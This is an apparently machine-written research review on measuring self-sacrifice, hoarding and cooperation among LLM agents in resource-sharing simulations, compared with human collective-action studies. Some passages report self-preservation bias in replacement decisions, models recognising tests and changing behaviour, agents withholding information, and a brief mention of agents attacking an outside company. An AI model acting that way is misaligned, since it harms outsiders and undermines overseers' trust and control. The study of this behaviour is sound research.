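Instead, the donor uses 40 units deciding what to do and gives its partner 200, leaving the donor with 160. It answers a question in the last round, and its expected final balance is 190. The partner uses 150 units on a question worth 500. It has a 60% chance of success, so its expected final balance is 350.

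- Own loss: 460 − 190 = 270
- Group gain: (190 + 350) − 460 = 80

The donor loses and the group gains, so this is a sacrifice. If the partner had only a 20% chance, the group's expected final total would be 340 units, a loss of 120. The donation helps the group only if the partner's chance is above 44%.

| Own loss | Group gain | Would another action have helped the group more? | Type of action |
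|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Yes or no | Sacrifice |
| Positive | Zero or negative | Yes or no | Wasted sacrifice, if the agent meant to help |
| Zero | Zero | No | Mutual benefit |
| Zero | Zero | Yes | Selfishness |

The third column is necessary because both numbers are zero whenever the agent takes the action that is best for itself. Keeping the energy is best for both the donor and the group if the partner has a 20% chance, but it is selfish if the partner has a 60% chance, because the group misses out on 80 units.

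The closest existing measure, from *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, sorts each action into one of nine categories by whether the agent's reward and the system's reward each rose, fell or stayed the same. Comparing rewards before and after an action can mislead in other settings. In the Energy Society, an agent that tries a question and fails leaves both itself and the group worse off, but it has not sacrificed anything. An agent that takes a task worth 50 units and leaves one worth 200 for its partner ends up better off, although it gave up 150.

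The researcher can estimate the chances of success by playing the saved state forward 100 times with the donation and 100 times with each alternative, then averaging the results. A single run is not enough because even the good donation above has a 40% chance of producing nothing.

### Did the agent know what it was giving up?

Self-sacrifice requires awareness, which the researcher can test by asking the agent, before it acts, to forecast its chance of running out of energy and how much energy it and the group will end up with, with and without the donation. An agent that expects to lose energy and expects the group to gain it meets the first part of the test. If the replays show that the group did not gain on average, the sacrifice was wasted. These forecasts would show whether Gemma knowingly risked deactivation in the Energy Society.

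Asking for a forecast may prompt a calculation the agent would not otherwise have made. To avoid this, the researcher can make two copies of the saved state, ask for the forecast in one, and let the agent act without the question in the other.

An agent may forecast accurately and still not act on the forecast. In the shared-disaster game, agents often knew which strategy gave better results but did not follow it. The second part of the test therefore changes the partner's record from 60% correct to 20% and replays the decision. If the agent donates just as often, the information about the group's gain probably had no effect on its choice.

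### A score for hoarding

The hoarding score is the stock an agent holds minus the buffer that a planner with only the agent's information at that point would hold. The researcher should calculate the score in every round instead of judging by what remains at the end. A positive score counts as hoarding only if another agent could have used the surplus and the holder could have sent it.

Private and pooled stocks need separate scores. Suppose a planner would give each of five agents a buffer of 100 units if they could not share. If they can share and their shortages are independent, the group needs only √5 × 100 ≈ 224 units. If one agent holds 500 units and the others hold nothing, subtracting the 100-unit buffer from each agent's stock gives private scores of 400 for the first agent and −100 for each of the other four, which add up to zero. The pooled score is 500 − 224 = 276. The private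 scores show which agents hold too much and which are exposed to shortages, but only the pooled score shows that the group as a whole has stored too much.

The reserve gap in the energy-reserve study measures how far the stock of a shared resource falls below a target level.

Researchers more often report simpler measures, such as the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 when everyone holds the same amount to nearly 1 when one agent holds everything. It can help locate a hoard, but it doesn't measure how much the group holds or whether anyone needs it. If five agents each hold 4,000 spare units, the coefficient is 0. In the simulated Nepalese town, Regmi and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.67 at both the lowest and highest levels of tourism, although businesses earned far more at the highest. A rise in inequality is also not always a bad sign for the group. When Rehm turned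 on extended reasoning under fatal scarcity, the fishing groups' average Gini coefficient doubled from 0.087 to 0.174, even though more groups succeeded.

The rate of transfers shows whether resources move, but a rate of zero may mean only that nobody needed help, as in the version of the Energy Society where no agent ran out. A high rate may consist of gifts that achieve nothing. A more informative measure is the number of transfers divided by the number of rounds in which one agent had a surplus and another was short.

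The advantage of measuring spending from a windfall is that the researcher chooses at random who receives the money, so any difference in spending comes from the money itself. But an unspent windfall is not necessarily a hoard, so the test must compare the unspent amount with the buffer a planner would keep.

### An experiment with eight versions

A single experiment could measure both behaviours. Five agents would play 30 rounds under the rules of the Energy Society, except that their goal would be to maximise correct answers, either their own or the whole group's, so leftover energy would have no value. The experiment would vary whether supplies are abundant or scarce and whether agents can transfer energy. Without transfers, an agent could still sacrifice by leaving an easy question to a weaker teammate.

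The table gives the predictions of three hypotheses: that agents pursue the stated goal, that they help out of habit, and that they protect themselves regardless of the goal.

| Goal | Supply | Transfers | Pursue the goal | Help out of habit | Protect themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Abundant | Allowed | No gifts | Gifts that nobody needs | No gifts |
| Own | Abundant | Blocked | No sacrifice | Easy questions left to others | No sacrifice |
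| Own | Scarce | Allowed | No gifts; hoarding | Gifts to anyone who is short | No gifts; hoarding |
| Own | Scarce | Blocked | No sacrifice; private buffers | Easy questions left to others | No sacrifice; large stocks |
| Group | Abundant | Allowed | No gifts | Gifts that nobody needs | No gifts |
| Group | Abundant | Blocked | No sacrifice | Easy questions left to others | No sacrifice |
| Group | Scarce | Allowed | Gifts to productive teammates; small private stocks | Gifts to anyone who is short | No gifts; hoarding |
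| Group | Scarce | Blocked | Easy questions left to weaker teammates; larger private stocks | Easy questions left to others | No sacrifice; large stocks |

If agents pursue the goal, gifts should appear in only one of the eight versions. Blocking transfers should make agents with a group goal store more, because they can no longer rely on one another's reserves. Agents with their own goal were not relying on other agents' reserves, so their stocks should stay about the same.

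Hansen and colleagues have already run something close to the four versions with transfers allowed. The timing of their agents' transfers fits the first hypothesis, but the choice of recipients looks more like a habit of rescuing whoever has run out.

Replays that change one fact at a time, like Rehm's ballots, can distinguish these possibilities. The researcher saves the simulation's state just before a gift, then reruns it with a change to the partner's record, the donor's remaining energy, the number of rounds left or whether deactivation is permanent. An agent that pursues the group's goal should stop giving when the partner's record becomes poor, while one with a rescue habit should keep giving. An agent that protects itself should respond mainly to its own remaining energy and to whether its deactivation is permanent.

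### How many runs are enough?

Gemma ran out of energy in none of its five runs with the individual objective and in two of its five with the shared one. If the objective made no difference, those two runs would be equally likely to be any of the 45 possible pairs among the ten runs. In 20 of those pairs, both runs have the same objective, so a split this uneven would happen by chance 20 times in 45 (two-sided exact p = 0.44). With five runs for each objective, the split would have to be at least none against four to reach the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.048).

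The evidence is stronger for the donations than for the deactivations. If Gemma donated in all five runs with the shared objective and in none of the others, the p-value is 0.008.

The runs with the two objectives shared random seeds, so a researcher could also compare them in pairs. A paired exact test for a yes-or-no outcome counts only the pairs whose results differ. If all five pairs changed in the same direction, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so five pairs are too few to reach 0.05. Regmi and colleagues faced a similar limit. When they swapped the language model in nine matched pairs of runs, every outcome reached the lowest p-value their test allowed, 0.004. When they removed memory, they had six pairs and a lowest possible p-value of 0.031, so their failure to find an economic effect is weak evidence that memory does not matter.

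Suppose the true chance of deactivation is 20% with one objective and 40% with the other. The number of runs needed for each is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With these figures, *n* = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24)/0.04 ≈ 79, or about 80 runs for each objective. An exact test is more conservative and needs about 90 runs for each. Five runs for each objective would detect the difference only about 3% of the time.

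At 80 runs per version, the full experiment needs 640 runs for each language model. Testing whether scarcity changes the effect of the goal could take twice as many, because it compares two differences. The sacrifice and hoarding scores require fewer runs than a yes-or-no outcome. If the average scores of two versions differ by one standard deviation, about 17 runs of each are enough.

Researchers should count runs rather than decisions as the sample, because the agents in a run respond to one another and remember what they did before. Five agents make up to 150 decisions in 30 rounds, but if decisions within a run have a correlation of just 0.1, those 150 carry about as much information as nine independent ones. Similarly, a hundred replays of one saved moment provide a lot of information about that moment, but general conclusions require moments from many separate runs.

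### Small changes in wording

The Energy Society tested only one wording of each objective, and Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that different wording could change the results substantially. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should claim no more than robustness checks can support.

The clearest example in the follow-up study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played ten rounds, each with a prompt describing it as a strategic player that maximises its payoff. The researchers changed only the format of that description and ran each version 30 times. The copies cooperated 98%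 of the time when the description was a paragraph and 23% when it was a bullet list. Format changed cooperation by up to 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Interaction between agents can magnify the effect of format. The same change of format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 75 points when it played against a copy of itself and 27 points when it played against four scripted opponents. Claude and Gemini were also more sensitive against copies, while DeepSeek was less so. A replay that tests one agent at a time could therefore seriously underestimate how much the wording matters in a live group.

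One precaution is to spread the 80 runs of each version over ten wordings of the prompt, with eight runs for each. This adds no runs, but the results will be less precise if the wordings have very different effects.

### Recognising the test or playing a part

A model may also recognise a simulation as an experiment and behave as it thinks the experiment requires. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits 576 social simulations from 350 papers. Given the instructions, six recent models correctly identified what each simulation was testing 65% of the time, compared with 51% for older models in an earlier pilot. Simulations of public goods and shared resources were especially easy to recognise, and at least half of the models identified the purpose of about nine in ten of them.

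One of the audit's reproductions suggests that recognition can change behaviour, though it does not necessarily do so. In the original design, agents saw a full list of who was friends or enemies with whom, and 61% of their groups of three settled into patterns that match a well-known theory of social balance. When agents had to work out relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34%. The new design also gave the agents more varied backgrounds, which seems to explain about half of the drop.

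Researchers can probably best disguise a test of sacrifice as ordinary work, such as a task with a shared computing budget and a deadline. They can also show each wording of the prompt to a separate copy of the model, ask it to identify the purpose, and check whether the wordings that reveal the purpose produce different results.

Sometimes the prompt tells the agents how to behave. In one simulation of fake news, agents were instructed to show confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits one's beliefs. When the auditors deleted that instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. The Energy Society's instruction to treat staying active as a primary motivation could likewise create some of the self-protection that an experimenter might attribute to the model.

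A method from *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) can show how much a choice depends on the assigned role. In the study, 23 models decided in a series of scenarios whether to replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better. Each model made every decision twice, once as the existing system and once as its proposed replacement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself in both roles in 3.5% of the scenarios, and a non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast did so in 77.7%.

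A model that answered at random would favour itself in both roles in 25% of scenarios, so how often a model does this is hard to interpret alone. A useful comparison is how often a model votes against itself in both roles. Migliarini and colleagues found this extremely rare.

The same idea works for donations, where a model can consider one saved decision as the donor, as the partner and as a neutral adviser. If it recommends the gift only as the partner, it is favouring its own side. If it makes the gift as the donor but advises against it as the neutral adviser, it may be playing a generous character rather than working out what helps the group.

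### Short runs and single models

A short run can show the wrong direction of change. In Regmi and colleagues' only 26-week run, the Gini coefficient rose slightly over the first two weeks, then fell sharply until about week 10 and levelled off. If the run had stopped after two weeks, the town would have appeared to be growing more unequal. If agents know which round is the last, those that help in the hope of being helped in return have no reason to continue. Ending each run at a random round would reduce this effect.

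The choice of model can affect the results more than the feature under study. Replacing the model in the simulated town raised the number of agents that moved between wealth groups by 62%, while removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on that number. In the Energy Society, the energy used per token depended on the model's size, so it is difficult to tell whether Gemma gave so much because of its training or because its tokens used little energy and left it with more to spare. An experimenter could find out by varying the energy used per token separately from the model.

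### Replications and audits

The PIMMUR audit reproduced five simulations after changing the parts of their design that it criticized. The original effect weakened or disappeared in four of them. The fifth, about how social networks grow, gave much the same result. These reproductions show that most of the conclusions depended on features that had little to do with the claimed cause. The original figures could still be correct, because the reproductions used different designs.

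Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) had more success with a more direct repetition. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, they repeated the fishing experiments with GovSim, the simulation on which Rehm later built. They confirmed that large models could maintain the fishery and that smaller ones generally failed unless prompted to consider what would happen if everyone overfished. However, they did only three runs per setup, and they had to repair the original setup files, which did not work.

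Ye and colleagues suggest matching the amount of checking to the claim. A simulation that only generates ideas needs a modest audit, one that explains why something happens needs more, and one that guides policy needs the most. Their audit procedure has four possible verdicts, which would apply to the claim that a shared objective causes self-sacrifice as follows:

- **Robust:** donations appear across different wordings, models and energy prices.
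- **Scope-limited:** they appear only under certain meaningful conditions, such as scarcity.
- **Implementation-sensitive:** they disappear when "TOTAL" and "ALL" are no longer in capitals.
- **Inconclusive:** there are too few runs to tell.

The audits are open to the same doubts. Ye and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 in a simulated social network with 100 agents in both of their papers. In the first paper, showing agents more posts made them interact more with like-minded agents, while changing how often agents were active made no significant difference. In the follow-up, the results were the other way round. The setups may have differed in ways that explain this, but a single audit is a risky basis for deciding which features of a sacrifice experiment to check.

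## How does this compare with collective action in human groups?

Social scientists have used games to measure how people share resources and danger. Several research teams have now put language models into the same games, which allows some direct comparisons.

### Leaving the cost to others

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, because each of them benefits whether or not they help. The public-goods game in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows why. Seven players receive 20 tokens each in every round and can keep them or put them into a pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally. A player that contributes *c* tokens to a pool of *C* ends the round with

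20 − *c* + 1.6*C*/7.

Each contributed token returns only 1.6/7 ≈ 0.23 tokens to the player who contributed it. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A player who keeps all their tokens while the other six contribute everything ends with 47.4.

Olson expected large groups to do worst, because each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. With the same multiplier, a member gets back 0.80 for each token contributed in a group of two, but only 0.016 in a group of 100. A group in which one member gets most of the benefit is an exception. If one shipping company gets 70% of the benefit from a lighthouse, it gets back 1.12 for each token it contributes, so it will pay for the lighthouse by itself and the smaller companies will use it for free. Otherwise, Olson thought, a large group needs compulsion, such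 as taxes, or rewards for contributors only, such as insurance for union members. In later experiments by Isaac and Walker (1988), people gave less when each token returned less, but larger groups gave no less when the return stayed the same.

An agent with a shared objective counts all 1.6 tokens that the group gains from each token contributed, not just its own share of 0.23, so it has no reason to hold back. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds under a prompt that explained the rules but gave no objective. The four models without extended reasoning contributed between 14 and 19 tokens on average and never gave five or fewer. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, averaged 5.4 tokens and gave five or fewer 69% of the time. Its stated reason for one such choice was that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff.

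Another reasoning model, o3-mini, never gave so little at its medium reasoning setting, so this does not show that reasoning models in general free-ride. At its high setting, o3-mini gave that little 30% of the time, but that figure comes from a single run.

Newer models vary even more. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time, although that figure comes from single-round games and the models played repeated rounds. The models' cooperation rate fell from 50% to 1.5% across successive generations of OpenAI's small models and rose from 8% to 57% across Google's Flash models.

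In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 responded more strongly to a partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. They also cooperated every time in a game where cooperating was best for each player. If better reasoning mostly makes a model follow its incentives more closely, it should help a group whose members actually share a goal.

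People's contributions usually start near half of what they have and fall to around 15% by the tenth round. Many people are conditional cooperators, who give if others do but often slightly less, so the average drifts down. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, looked for this decline in eleven open models, most of them small. Eight started close to the human level, but only one of the eleven declined, while seven gave more by the end and three gave exactly the same. Contributions from a simple program that followed the conditional-cooperation rule fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's do. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found a decline over ten rounds in three other models, so not all models differ from people in this way.

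People also respond more than the models to the risk of disaster. Huynh and colleagues gave their models a shared-disaster game. In the original version with people, groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Four of the five models contributed almost the same amount at both risk levels.

Olson's concern about large groups also applies to AI agents when operators copy whatever earns most. For *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies as programs, half with a "collective" attitude and half with a "selfish" one. They then simulated 512 users who tended to imitate higher earners. In their public-goods game, a contribution of 1 returned 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Across the three games, selfish strategies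 came to dominate in the larger groups and led to poor results for those groups. The fair-share model did well in Huynh and colleagues' larger populations, but it still played in groups of six.

### Pastures and fisheries

The ecologist Garrett Hardin applied similar reasoning to shared resources in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and one more cow would earn its owner 100 but lower the value of all the herds together by 150. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, or 15, so he adds the cow. Every herder does the same until the pasture is bare. Hardin saw two remedies, private property and coercive limits on use.

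Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes groups that managed shared resources through their own rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Farmers around Valencia have shared irrigation water for centuries and settle disputes at a weekly court. Ostrom compared such cases with others that had failed, including fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka, and identified eight features that the lasting ones tended to have. The second column of the table lists how each might apply to agents that share a quota of computing time.

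| Feature of lasting human groups | Possible counterpart for agents |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | A fixed list of agents with access |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Limits that follow the quota's actual refill rate |
| Users help to change the rules | Agents, or the people they work for, vote on limits |
| Monitors who answer to the users | A usage log that every agent can read |
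| Penalties that start small | A short delay first, loss of access for repeated breaches |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A mediator that can rule on a claim quickly |
| Outside authorities accept the group's rules | The operator leaves reasonable limits in place |
| Large systems consist of smaller groups | Team quotas within a company-wide one |

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for the principles. Most of this evidence comes from comparing communities, so some of the communities' success may be due to trust that existed before the rules.

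Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, created GovSim to test whether language models could sustain a shared resource, as Ostrom's villagers did. Five agents shared a lake, a pasture or a clean river for up to 12 months. Each resource started at 100 units and doubled every month up to that limit, so the group could take 50 units a month, or 10 each, without depleting it. The instructions encouraged neither cooperation nor greed.

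GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models, kept the resource going to the end in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%). Most models never did. All of them are now obsolete, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. The effect of conversation is probably more likely to hold for newer models. In a separate comparison, agents that could talk overused the resource 21% less. Adding a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others reduced GPT-4o's successful runs from 8 to 5.

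In the 2025 reproduction by Curvo and colleagues, GPT-4o succeeded in all three runs. This result can't be compared directly with 53.3%, because they ran only the fishery, where models had done best in the original study. Their new experiments with mixed groups are more informative. Four copies of DeepSeek-V3 could sustain the fishery with one GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that overfished when grouped with its own copies. With two weaker agents, the fishery survived in one run out of three, and with three or more it always collapsed. The weaker agents usually cut their catch once the others had explained the problem, but agents could not talk until after the first harvest, and by then the lake was often too depleted.

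Curvo and colleagues also reversed the problem by having agents remove rubbish from a shared house before it became uninhabitable. The mathematics was the same, yet most models that had emptied the lake of fish kept the house liveable. Some groups discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. People share chores this way, so the models may have been following a familiar arrangement instead of working out what the group needed.

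Gupta, Zhong and colleagues tested Ostrom's ideas more directly in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Their agents had to discover from experience how fishing affected the stock. In some versions they could vote each round on a shared norm, and in others they could learn from members that had earned more. With three models, groups that could only vote lasted an average of 27 of a possible 50 rounds. Groups that could only learn from high earners lasted 18, and groups that could do neither lasted 16. Voting on a norm helped, while learning from high earners made little difference, perhaps because the agents with the biggest catches looked most successful until the fish ran out.

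Restraint could also be harmful. When fish were plentiful, some groups of smaller models that started with altruistic norms caught too little and starved, even though the stock was not at risk. Rules do not guarantee success either, since the agents that wrote their own laws in Rehm's simulation usually failed when the lake could not feed everyone.

### Paying to punish

Someone has to enforce a rule, and enforcement is itself a public good. Everyone benefits when a free-rider reforms, but only the punisher bears the burden of punishing. Olson's argument implies that selfish people would leave enforcement to others as well.

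Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found that many people will pay to punish others who contribute little to a group, even when they gain nothing from it. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), 240 students played a public-goods game in groups of four. Each had 20 units of money per round, and every unit contributed returned 0.4 to each member. In one version, players could then spend 1 unit to take 3 from another player. The experimenters changed the groups every round so that nobody met the same person twice and no punisher could benefit from the target's better behaviour later.

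| Contribution in the last of six rounds | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.9% of players | |
| 5 units or less | 75.6% | |
| 15 units or more | | 77.8% |
| All 20 units | | 38.9% |

More than 84% of the players punished someone at least once, and about three quarters of the punishments came from above-average contributors and fell on below-average ones. The punisher lost money and strangers gained from it, but the act may not have been self-sacrifice. The players reported a lot of anger towards free-riders, and a person who only wants to hurt a free-rider is not trying to help the group.

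Punishment does not always raise contributions among people. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar experiment in 16 cities and found that in some of them, players often punished those who gave the most, and contributions rose little or not at all.

Language models punish less, relative to how often they reward, than people do. In the game by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents could choose each round whether to join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. In an earlier human experiment with the same design, people ended up in that group 93% of the time and punished 1.66 times for every reward. Llama 3.3 70B joined it almost every time and contributed about as much as the people did, but punished once for every 17 rewards. None of the nine models or settings used punishment more than reward.

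When Bin Tareaf gave agents the option to punish, final contributions fell in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53 percentage points. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment. This could happen if agents punished the wrong targets, as people did in some of the cities, or if the punished agents did not understand why they were penalized.

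### Dying for a group

People sometimes give up far more than money for their group. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles tried to explain how such generosity could evolve together with hostility to outsiders. *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) traces the basic idea back to Darwin.

*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* describes a simulation by Choi and Bowles in which group members inherited two separate tendencies. Altruists made sacrifices to benefit their own group, while parochial individuals avoided peaceful dealings with outsiders and provoked harmful conflicts. Either tendency alone put its carrier at a disadvantage, but the two could spread together because groups with many members who had both were more likely to fight and to win, and the winners replaced the losers.

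The simulation shows only that this could have happened. The theory implies that during a conflict, people who are kinder to their own group should be less kind to outsiders. *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* tests this prediction in the field. According to *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism*, the evidence that the two tendencies occur together is mixed.

AI agents have no history of war, but a shared objective can produce a similar pattern more simply. An agent that maximises the total energy of its own group gives no weight to anyone else's, so it will harm an outsider whenever doing so benefits the group. The July agents' attack on Hugging Face likewise required only indifference to the company, not hostility.

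Psychologists have also studied what makes individuals willing to die for a group. William Swann, Ángel Gómez and colleagues use the term "identity fusion" for a feeling of oneness with a group. One way to measure it is to show people pairs of circles representing themselves and the group, and ask which pair best shows their relationship with the group. Strongly fused people choose the pair in which their own circle lies entirely inside the group's. In *Dying and Killing for One's Group* (2010), Spaniards who were fused with their country were more likely than others to say they would jump in front of a runaway trolley to save fellow Spaniards.

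People risk nothing when they only imagine jumping, so these answers may reflect how people like to see themselves more than what they would do. FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) asked people how much money they would give up to spare someone else electric shocks. People who faced the real choice kept much more money than people who only imagined it.

In *Brothers in Arms*, Whitehouse and colleagues (2014) surveyed 179 Libyan revolutionaries during the 2011 war. When asked which group they felt most fused with, 45% of front-line fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28% of those in support roles. The fighters had risked their lives, but fighting together may have caused the fusion instead of the other way round, and the survey could not include anyone who had already died.

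The same doubt applies to the models that approved their own removal on Rehm's ballots, where nothing happened to the voters.

### Hoarding because others might

Hoarding can also be a collective-action problem. Diamond and Dybvig (1983) explained in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* how sensible savers can ruin a sound bank. Suppose 100 people deposit £100 each and the bank lends out all £10,000. The loans will double in value by the end of the year, but if the bank calls them in early, it gets back only what it lent. It promises £120 to anyone who withdraws before then and expects 25 people to need their money early.

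If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays out £3,000 and the remaining £7,000 grows to £14,000. The other 75 savers get about £187 each, so they are right to wait. But if 67 people withdraw, those who wait get only £119 each, less than the £120 they could have withdrawn. If everybody tries to withdraw, the bank runs out after paying 83 people in full. Each saver should therefore do whatever most of the others do, and a rumour can make a safe bank fail. Deposit insurance prevents this by removing the reason to rush, and if people believe in it, the insurer may never have to pay.

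A saver who cared only about the group's total would not join a bank run unless they needed the money, because withdrawing £120 forces the bank to call in loans that would have grown to £240. Agents with a shared objective should therefore be much less prone to runs, provided that each believes the others have the same goal and will take only what they need.

Panic buying works in a similar way, since a shopper who expects empty shelves tomorrow has good reason to buy today. It can happen without anyone holding far too much. O'Connell, de Paula and Smith (2021) found that British households' demand for staples rose before the first COVID-19 lockdown mainly because more households than usual bought them, while the average amount per trip rose only slightly. A shop whose 1,000 customers each buy one pack a fortnight normally needs 500 packs a week, but it needs 1,000 if they all buy in the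 same week, even though nobody takes more than one.

Groups of AI agents could have the same problem with a shared quota. Each agent might set aside a modest buffer that looks reasonable on its own, but together the buffers could empty the pool. A shared objective does not prevent this, because each agent may believe the group will need its buffer.

### What remains after the free-rider has gone

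Olson's free-rider problem disappears if agents truly share an objective, but telling them to share one may not be enough. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. Each agent had tasks that required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could send requests and replies without using up any resources, and they kept a copy of any information they sent.

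A simple program that always asked and always shared completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that, o3-mini 50% and o3 only 17%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request honestly, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 only had to answer, o3 reached 15%. In their recorded reasoning, agents also explicitly decided to withhold information.

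Withholding probably does not fully explain the results for every model. In the ordinary version, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, yet its performance fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests. It may have handled the many automatic requests badly. Even so, the experiment shows that language models can fail to help when helping requires no sacrifice and they are instructed to help, a situation in which Olson's selfish member would have no reason to refuse.

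Agents that want the same result still have to divide the work. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model eight balls to collect in ten steps. The agents could not communicate, and if both chose the same ball, neither got it. With random variation switched off, they never finished. After each collision, they changed their choices in the same way and collided again. Calling one Leader and the other Follower did not help, because the labels did not assign particular balls to either agent.

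Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice helped only somewhat. The predictions were more than 90% accurate when the agents needed to choose the same ball, but about 30% accurate when they needed to choose different ones. People in a volunteer's dilemma at least differ in courage, patience and eyesight, and these differences can determine who acts.

### Copies and instructions

Similarity can also make cooperation easier. If seven exact copies always make the same choice in the public-goods game, each ends with 32 tokens if they all contribute or 20 if they all keep their tokens, and none can get the 47.4 that a lone free-rider would earn. Douglas Hofstadter made a similar argument in the 1980s and called it superrationality.

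The match does not have to be perfect. Suppose each of the other six copies makes the same choice as the agent with probability *q*. Contributing 20 tokens brings the agent back about 4.6 from its own contribution. If it treats its choice as evidence about the others, it can also expect 27.4(2*q* − 1) more from them than if it kept its tokens. Contributing looks better when

4.6 + 27.4(2*q* − 1) > 20,

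which means that *q* must be above about 0.78. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to contribute, since the agent's choice does not cause the others'. People can rarely rely on it in any case, because they don't know one another's minds that well.

Agents also differ from people in how easily an operator can change what they pursue. Huynh and colleagues told each model, in an opening added to a neutral prompt, that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows the average contribution out of 40 units when there was no risk of disaster, so giving helped nobody.

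| Model | Neutral prompt | With the added opening |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Wording affects people too. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) found that players cooperated about twice as often in a Prisoner's Dilemma when it was called the "Community Game" instead of the "Wall Street Game". But people still have families, reputations and living expenses, whatever the game is called. For three of the five models, one sentence about the goal removed most of the giving. Grok's contributions hardly changed, so not every model is this easy to redirect.

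The comparison is weakest for death. A soldier who dies loses everything, and the army may need years to replace them. If an operator can replace a stopped agent for 5 units of energy, the group loses only that energy and whatever the agent knew but had not written down. A group of agents can therefore gain from losing a member in many situations where a human group would not, so the two groups' rates of sacrifice are not comparable. Fear of death also gives people a reason to check whether a sacrifice is necessary, and an agent that counts only the group's total lacks this safeguard.

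## Which changes in design alter the behaviour?

Designers can build in some of the safeguards that these agents lack. Most experiments on design changes measured cooperation or completed work, so applying their results to self-sacrifice and hoarding takes some inference.

### Different inputs for identical agents

Copies of a model that receive the same information tend to make the same choice, even when the group needs them to split up. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studied this with 16 agents that each had one job to submit to either of two simulated servers. Server A had failed and then recovered enough to process six jobs a round, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. Server B could process two.

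The researchers fixed the early rounds so that nine agents still had a job to submit in the last round, and showed all nine a record of a successful request to server A. The two servers could have completed eight jobs. In four of the five models tested, all or nearly all of the agents chose A, and about six jobs succeeded. Choosing A was also worse for the individual agents, since each had a two-in-three chance of success there and any one of them would have been certain to succeed by switching to B.

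In another test, agents also saw a number between 0 and 1, with no explanation of its purpose. The table shows the average number of jobs completed in 24 groups.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

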